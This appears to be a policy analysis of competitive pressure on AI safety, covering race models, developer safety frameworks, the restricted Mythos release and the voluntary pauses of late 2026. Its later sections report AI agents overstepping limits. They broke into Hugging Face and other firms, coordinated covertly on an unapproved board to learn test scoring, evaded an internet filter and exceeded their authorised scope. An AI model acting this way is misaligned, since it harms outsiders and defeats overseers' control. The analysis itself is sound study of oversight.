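When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. If the capability gap between them is *Δ* and the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s − Δ* to overtake. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 *− e*). The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no greater than *Δ/e*, so the leader chooses *Δ/e*, or 1 if that is lower. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 1 *− µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *µ* is less than *e*.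 For larger *µ*, it is higher than this formula gives by (*µ − e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µⁿ*).

With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

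Lower enmity always reduces the danger, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

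The paper reports a surprising result, that information increases the danger. Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameter values. In the table, full knowledge is safer at *e* = 0.5, but for two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 the risk is 42% with full knowledge, compared with 33% when each team knows only its own capability.

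### Fitting the race model to OpenAI

OpenAI's position is closest to the full-information case, because public benchmarks show roughly how near the runner-up is. In that case, a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI in 2025. Pressure from close rivals would explain shorter testing periods, but so would faster tests, which is the explanation OpenAI gives.

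To compare these explanations, suppose automation halves the time that every team needs for a given level of safety. Each score becomes *c − s*/2, which ranks the teams as 2*c − s* would, so the effect is the same as doubling *µ*. The two teams in the first example would raise their safety from 1/2 to 1 and lose as much time to precautions as before. The other two information cases give the same result. In this race, teams use faster tests to gain more safety in the same time, and they shorten testing only after safety is complete. Automation alone would therefore not explain a cut from months to days unless OpenAI thought longer testing would reveal almost nothing more. That is possible for a small update, but hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that one round of tests gives only a lower bound.

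This argument depends on the race model's assumptions, some of which fit the industry badly. OpenAI released GPT-4, then GPT-4o, then o3, and none of them ended the race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, suggests that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Coming second is less serious in such a race, because a developer that falls behind can take the lead a few months later. The pressure remains, though, especially when the gap is small. The paper also points out that being first may not be an advantage, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old suggests that being early has some value in this market, even though no lead lasts long.

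Repeated releases also make every developer's safety matter, not just the winner's. If five developers each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Armstrong and colleagues would count only the first release. They also assume that a team bears all the harm from a disaster it causes, whereas a real company may pay for only part of the damage.

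### Customers, courts and regulators

Askell and colleagues agree that competition can start a race to the bottom on safety, but they ask why this doesn't happen in every industry, since a drug company also earns more if it sells a new medicine sooner. They argue that established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Customers avoid products they believe to be unsafe, injured people sue, and regulators set minimum standards. Together these pressures raise the "bottom" to a level of safety that most people accept.

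The same authors doubt that these forces are strong enough in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and the developer may not be able to either. Many of the people harmed will be neither customers nor staff, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company can pay. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company can move to another country. With GPT-4o, for example, the public learned of the one-week evaluation about two months after the launch, and only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Customers willing to pay more for a better-tested model had no way to identify one.

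Developers might still agree to keep up their safety work while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues think this is more likely when companies trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if none of them cooperate. It also helps if a company that keeps the agreement loses little when a rival breaks it, and if the rival gains little from breaking it. Close competition for customers makes the last two conditions hard to meet.

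OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers some support for the view that outside consequences matter. Four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety reviews at each stage of development and that its new requirements slowed its releases. Customers, courts and regulators can see an attack on another company's computers, but they usually cannot see that a test ended too early.

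### Rivals in the written policies

In April 2025, OpenAI made competition a consideration in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That version sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, where severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented way to cause such harm. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model with a High capability, and during development as well if the capability is Critical.

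A section on "marginal risk" then allows an exception. OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has built or released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once a rival has made a dangerous capability available.

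Critics saw the clause as a sign that OpenAI would weaken the policy under pressure. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". Others praised the clearer risk categories and OpenAI's willingness to publish them.

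The conditions prevent two developers that both follow the clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But either may weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than those of the least careful frontier developer. If that developer has almost no safeguards, the only real limit left is the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. Several companies could each decide that the risk they added was too small to matter, even though together they had added a great deal.

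OpenAI narrowed its testing in the same update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see it updated. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for the ability to manipulate people, and said it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. One outside researcher thought this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before a model is in use. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models come close to posing them. She also criticised the focus on "frontier" models. That week OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

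Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

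Unlike OpenAI's exception, which depends on what a rival has done, Anthropic's new rule depends on how close a rival is. It resembles the formula *s = Δ/e*, under which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The best argument for the change also comes from the race model. If only the winner's safety matters, a careful developer that pauses and falls behind has prevented nothing and may have handed the lead to a less careful one. That argument is weaker if every release matters, because holding back any dangerous model then removes some risk. And if every developer adopted the same rule in a close race, nobody would have to pause, however dangerous the models became. A company can still choose to wait under this rule, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run in late 2026.

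In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

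## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release and an unauthorised entry

By April 2026 Anthropic had finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to offer to the public. It gave about 40 companies access so that they could fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. A few people outside those companies were using it on the day of the announcement. In June Anthropic released two newer models of the same class, but withdrew them three days later because of an order from the US Commerce Department.

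### The leaks of March 2026

The public first learned of the model by accident. The system behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Anthropic blocked public access to the files after journalists told it about them, and blamed human error.

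One file, described in Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was larger than its Opus models and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company planned to give selected organisations early access, to give them a head start in defending against attacks by models of this kind. The draft also gave another reason for a slow launch: the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

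Days later the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). Claude Code sends requests to a model and acts on the answers, so its source code doesn't contain the model. Anthropic said the website files didn't involve its AI systems or security architecture either. Publishing mistakes like these are weak evidence about how well a company guards its weights, but these ones gave rivals and attackers early notice that a valuable model existed.

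### Access for about 40 companies

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model for defensive security work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco.

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in. Repairing it takes longer, because the program's owner has to write a patch and every user has to install it. If defenders and attackers get the model on the same day, attackers may have weeks to exploit flaws that defenders already know about. Restricted release is meant to let defenders start repairs before attackers get the model.

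Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026). The company had used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla said a preview of the model had helped it find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in its tests that the model could plan and carry out multi-stage break-ins, but only inconsistently. Central banks and regulators in several regions still issued warnings.

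### Entry through a contractor

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so already had credentials. The group worked out where to find Mythos Preview with the help of information about Anthropic's practices exposed in an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

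Bloomberg's source was one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but it can't show what they had done with the model over the previous two weeks. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the source said the group had used it only for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

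David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, was not surprised by the entry. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to the model, so somebody was bound to let it leak. He may have undercounted, because the forum member worked for one of Anthropic's suppliers, which a list of Glasswing partners would not include. Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but his only evidence was how easy the entry had been.

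Anthropic gave more details in August in a report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The route had been open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into the company's core networks.

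This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported. Both accounts involve contractors and an April discovery, and the two weeks match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. But Bloomberg's source described an online group that included one contractor, while the August report describes several contractors and a technical flaw.

In both accounts, Anthropic's own monitoring did not catch the intruders. The company acted within 90 minutes once somebody told it, but the intruders had already had the model for two weeks.

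The August report also showed how little Anthropic had monitored this part of its operations. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also kept this traffic out of Anthropic's review systems. Many of the firms that hired these workers could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker the filters were designed to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job testing its models.

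Anthropic later had another of its models search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Authorised testing explained all but 62 of the rest, and staff who read those 62 found no clear misuse. The search is reassuring about biology, but it was not designed to find people looking for software flaws, the danger that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

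### Unauthorised use compared with stolen weights

The intruders used Mythos Preview without having a copy of it. They sent requests to computers running the model and received only its answers. They therefore could not retrain the model, run it in private or sell copies, and they lost all access when Anthropic closed the route.

If they had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have ended the incident in 90 minutes or at all, because cancelling a key does not affect a file already on someone else's disk.

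The intruders could still keep the model's answers. For most models that is a minor loss, but a description of an unknown browser flaw stays useful to an attacker until the browser's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix. The intruders could have collected many such descriptions in two weeks with Mythos Preview. Saved answers can also be used to train another model, a process called distillation, although a handful of people could gather only a small amount in that time.

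Anthropic also had less control than usual over this hosted model, because Mythos Preview ran without its blocking filters for biology on the contractors' route. Anthropic had considered biological risk serious enough to run trials, described in the model's system card, of how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology procedures.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, including power, healthcare and communications companies, bringing the total to about 200. The company said it expected to offer models of this class to customers within weeks, once the safeguards were complete. LeoDex's brief summary of the announcement, *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, adds that Glasswing partners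 had found more than 10,000 critical flaws, and that Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models in six to twelve months, possibly without comparable protections.

The new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came out on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement. Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its use for certain security tasks, including finding software flaws, while Mythos 5 was less restricted.

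Anthropic therefore justified the wider release by saying that it could now block the dangerous uses. It did not claim that the capability had become harmless. On that reasoning, the June release is consistent with the April decision, provided the safeguards hold. But the safeguards would not stop someone who stole the weights, so theft remained as dangerous as before.

Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that can "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The new wording may better describe what makes an attack possible, but a company that rewrites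 a limit as its models approach it invites the suspicion that it did so to avoid holding back a model.

### The Commerce Department's order

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both new models were now subject to export controls, which limit what may go to other countries or to foreign citizens, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including Anthropic employees who were not citizens.

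Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says the company did this to ensure it complied. To keep serving only Americans, it would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using each customer's account. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic says the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's security safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. If the bypass worked, it undermined the main justification for the June release. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer restrictions, and it did not stop Americans from using the same bypass.

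The order was hard to reconcile with the government's other conduct. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military use of Claude. Yet Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, among defenders, the security firm Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off.

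Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the controls. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published that month, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, and that developers should have to meet strong security standards for their weights. He wanted independent testers to assess the model first, and protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's order had the effect he proposed, but without that procedure. It did at least show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did for every customer.

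### A head start for defenders, or a postponed sale

The argument for the restricted release depends on the repairs made before the general release. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one widely used program before the public could use a model of this class. The total of more than 10,000 critical flaws found is less informative, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Nine weeks is a short time for a hospital or power company to update old systems, and many such organisations joined Glasswing only a week before the general release.

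Later evidence on misuse gives the policy some support. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the attackers it had caught used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But Anthropic could report only what it had detected, and in April it needed a tip to discover that people were using Mythos Preview without permission.

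The other reading is that Anthropic merely postponed a sale it was always going to make. The March draft supports this, since it presented early access as the first stage of a launch. Competition gave the company a reason not to wait much longer. If rivals were six to twelve months behind on 2 June, Anthropic's lead would last 34 to 60 weeks from 7 April. Waiting nine weeks would then lose 15% to 26% of the revenue from that lead, by the simple formula given earlier for the cost of a delay. The true loss was probably smaller, because customers could still buy Opus and, according to the draft, the model was not yet ready for general release.

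Anthropic's results also suggest that it could afford to wait. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available for only about three days of the second quarter, yet revenue that quarter more than doubled. Revenue might have risen further if the new models had been on sale for longer, but the company was not short of customers or cash without them. Anthropic could have held the models back for another month or two if the safeguards had needed more time, so competition alone does not explain the June date.

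The two readings are compatible, because Anthropic could have intended to sell the model from the start and still used the interval to protect other people's software. The disagreement is over whether it would have waited longer if the safeguards had not been ready. The June release doesn't show which side is right, because Anthropic said the safeguards were ready.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered a third explanation when he called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The suggestion is plausible, although Altman had an interest in making it as a competitor. A company that announces a product too powerful to sell gets attention, and big customers may conclude that its other products are good too. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, wrote that the decision could benefit a company preparing to sell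 shares in the long run. Anthropic filed its first, confidential IPO papers on 1 June, eight days before the new models came out. But the publicity also drew the attention of regulators. After the Commerce order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic obviously carried regulatory risk.

The leaked draft doesn't show whether Anthropic believed its own warnings, because the company wrote it for publication. Mozilla's patches and the British tests are better evidence, and they suggest that the danger was real even if the announcement exaggerated it. Warning of a real danger can still be good advertising, but Anthropic did not promote every unreleased model this way. Its August risk report disclosed a model, identified only as "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company had no plans to release.

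## Models held back in late 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay

From August to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up weeks of training and sales after models from several developers had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic postponed its next training run and some of its launches. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but these later decisions were voluntary.

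### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

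METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

No customer was involved, so filters on OpenAI's public products could not have prevented the attack. The attack confirmed METR's 2025 warning that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

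Other developers had similar accidents. KTVU reports that Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations and that, in May, Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Anthropic found the Claude attacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its attacks only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Meta blamed an attack by its Muse model on a mistake in setting up a test.

### OpenAI's August pause and GPT-6 Astra

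OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where developers test a model. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that OpenAI was slowing releases as well as development because of concerns about security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

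The pause was short. For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, on 3 September, starting with selected organisations.

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability on 1 September. This is the higher of the two danger thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

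OpenAI therefore responded to the rating by changing what it sold rather than withholding the model. A developer that blocks one kind of request loses some business from security firms, but it can still charge everyone else for programming, research and office work. This costs much less than withholding the model, as long as the filters work and nobody steals the weights.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

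OpenAI's second pause, in September, went further. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools such as web browsers. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both explanations could be true, since a company already worried about the earlier incidents would have more reason to react strongly to a new one.

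A halt this broad also stops the company's own researchers from using the models. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its ability to compete, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

On 28 September, news followed that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, an agent assigned to check one company's server for weaknesses would exceed its scope if it also attacked a supplier's server to reach the first. "Not reliably" could mean rare or frequent lapses, so it is hard to judge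 how cautious OpenAI was being.

A model with this fault is dangerous to outsiders, but it is also a poor product, because few businesses would give an agent that ignored its limits access to their email, code and payment systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could also expect people to trace such an attack back to it. Much of the likely damage would therefore have fallen on OpenAI, so commercial interest alone may have justified holding the model back. The decision is weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a model that served its customers well and mainly endangered outsiders.

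GPT-6 Astra had also been on sale for less than a month. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model could buy that one, so shelving an update to it lost OpenAI less revenue than shelving the original would have.

At about the same time, Google limited initial access to its new model Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November. Restricted access to one model is therefore weak evidence of how fast its developer is working on the next.

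### What Anthropic postponed

Amodei's first essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out in September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

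The second essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Press accounts differed on what was delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opens with a six-week pause in the release of the latest model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, covers only a delay in training. The essay describes three delays, and Johnson quotes Amodei on two of them, the pause in general releases and the limits on internal use.

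| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | From November to January, or longer if progress is too slow |
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough | Until they improve, with no date given |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not stated |

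Misuse classifiers are filters that detect harmful requests. General releases and pretraining were both paused, but Anthropic's six-week delay applies only to pretraining. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the two delays separately.

Anthropic kept its existing models on sale during the release pause, and Scripps News notes that the company had updated its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Those updates may have come before the pause, which Amodei wrote had begun "recently", or Anthropic may not count them as new frontier models.

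### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. This gives people time to study the model before it influences its successor. Amodei called the wait a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During the two weeks, staff can use the model for safety and security research once the company has approved it for internal use.

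The wait sets research back by less than two weeks, because Anthropic can still use the previous model and loses only the extra progress the new one would have made possible. That loss grows as models contribute more to research. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI.

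Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and to let a government agency extend it. If a developer finished such a model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of this research until the next was ready, so the developer's researchers would always be working one generation behind. A developer that finished one a year would be set back much less.

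A waiting period needs strong security, because it does nothing to protect the weights and could make them more attractive to steal. If a rival or foreign state with enough chips stole a new model on its first day, a 90-day rule could give the thief a three-month head start over the owner in using the model to build the next one.

### Moving the weights to guarded clusters

Anthropic has started to require separate computing clusters, with tightly restricted access, for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This leaves fewer computers for an outsider to attack and fewer employees who could copy a model, but it also makes the models less convenient for researchers to use.

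The company moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to security, alignment and related work. Constantin reports that more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. The transfers take these engineers away from improving the next product, and that loss will last beyond January if they stay in their new jobs.

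Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, because one badly protected key can matter more than thousands of outdated settings. Still, the systems protecting earlier models seem to have had many weaknesses.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports another measure, replacing outside software with programs written in-house. Attackers often reach a well-defended company through a supplier's software, and writing the software in-house closes that route. But new code has new flaws, and far fewer people will have examined it than a product with thousands of customers. If Claude writes the code, Anthropic also depends on Claude to help secure the computers that hold Claude's weights.

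### A law that binds every developer

The measures above apply only to Anthropic, but Amodei wants legislation to bind all companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to publicly report serious incidents and let in independent evaluators. Government agencies, or private testers licensed by the government, would examine the models.

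Under the proposal, the authorities could block a model's general release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk or lacked security to match its capability. Amodei's June essay had already called for a power to block dangerous models. The November version covers models unavailable outside the company in more detail, which would include models like those in the Hugging Face attack. Mynavi News reports that he wants clear procedures for these decisions, which the June order against Anthropic lacked.

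According to Johnson, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but he preferred blocking models that lack safeguards. A company can get a block lifted by making its model safer, whereas a cap on computing applies equally to careful and careless developers. Blocking requires someone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, though, and a developer under pressure to release will have good reason to argue that they are.

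Mowshowitz worries mainly about enforcement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The large companies already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He says that even the embedded evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

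He agrees with Amodei, however, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A developer that met every requirement in the legislation would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The prospect of paying would make it give more weight to damage to outsiders before releasing a model. Neither man thinks liability is enough without regulation.

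Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that the law would protect established companies. As Freedom Bunker reports, he argued that developers with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also thought Amodei had paid too little attention to who would control the regulator.

Legal costs alone seem unlikely to exclude many frontier competitors, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can usually afford audits. The waiting period could help newcomers, since it restrains whichever company has just made a large advance. Le Pogam's concern about the regulator is harder to answer. Officials would need technical advice, and many of the experts work at the companies they would regulate. If a standard were based on Anthropic's clusters and classifiers, Anthropic might meet it easily while a newcomer might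 need a long time, even if the newcomer had another way to be equally safe.

Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) cites safety experts who argue that it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban, and even a pause, as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

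### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold.

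OpenAI would measure a model's progress partly by its perplexity, which indicates how well it predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *n* words and gives the word that actually comes next a probability of *p₁* the first time, *p₂* the second time, and so on. Then

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 once and 1/8 once, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

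Developers can measure perplexity with little computing, even while a model is still in training. But the result depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold, so OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

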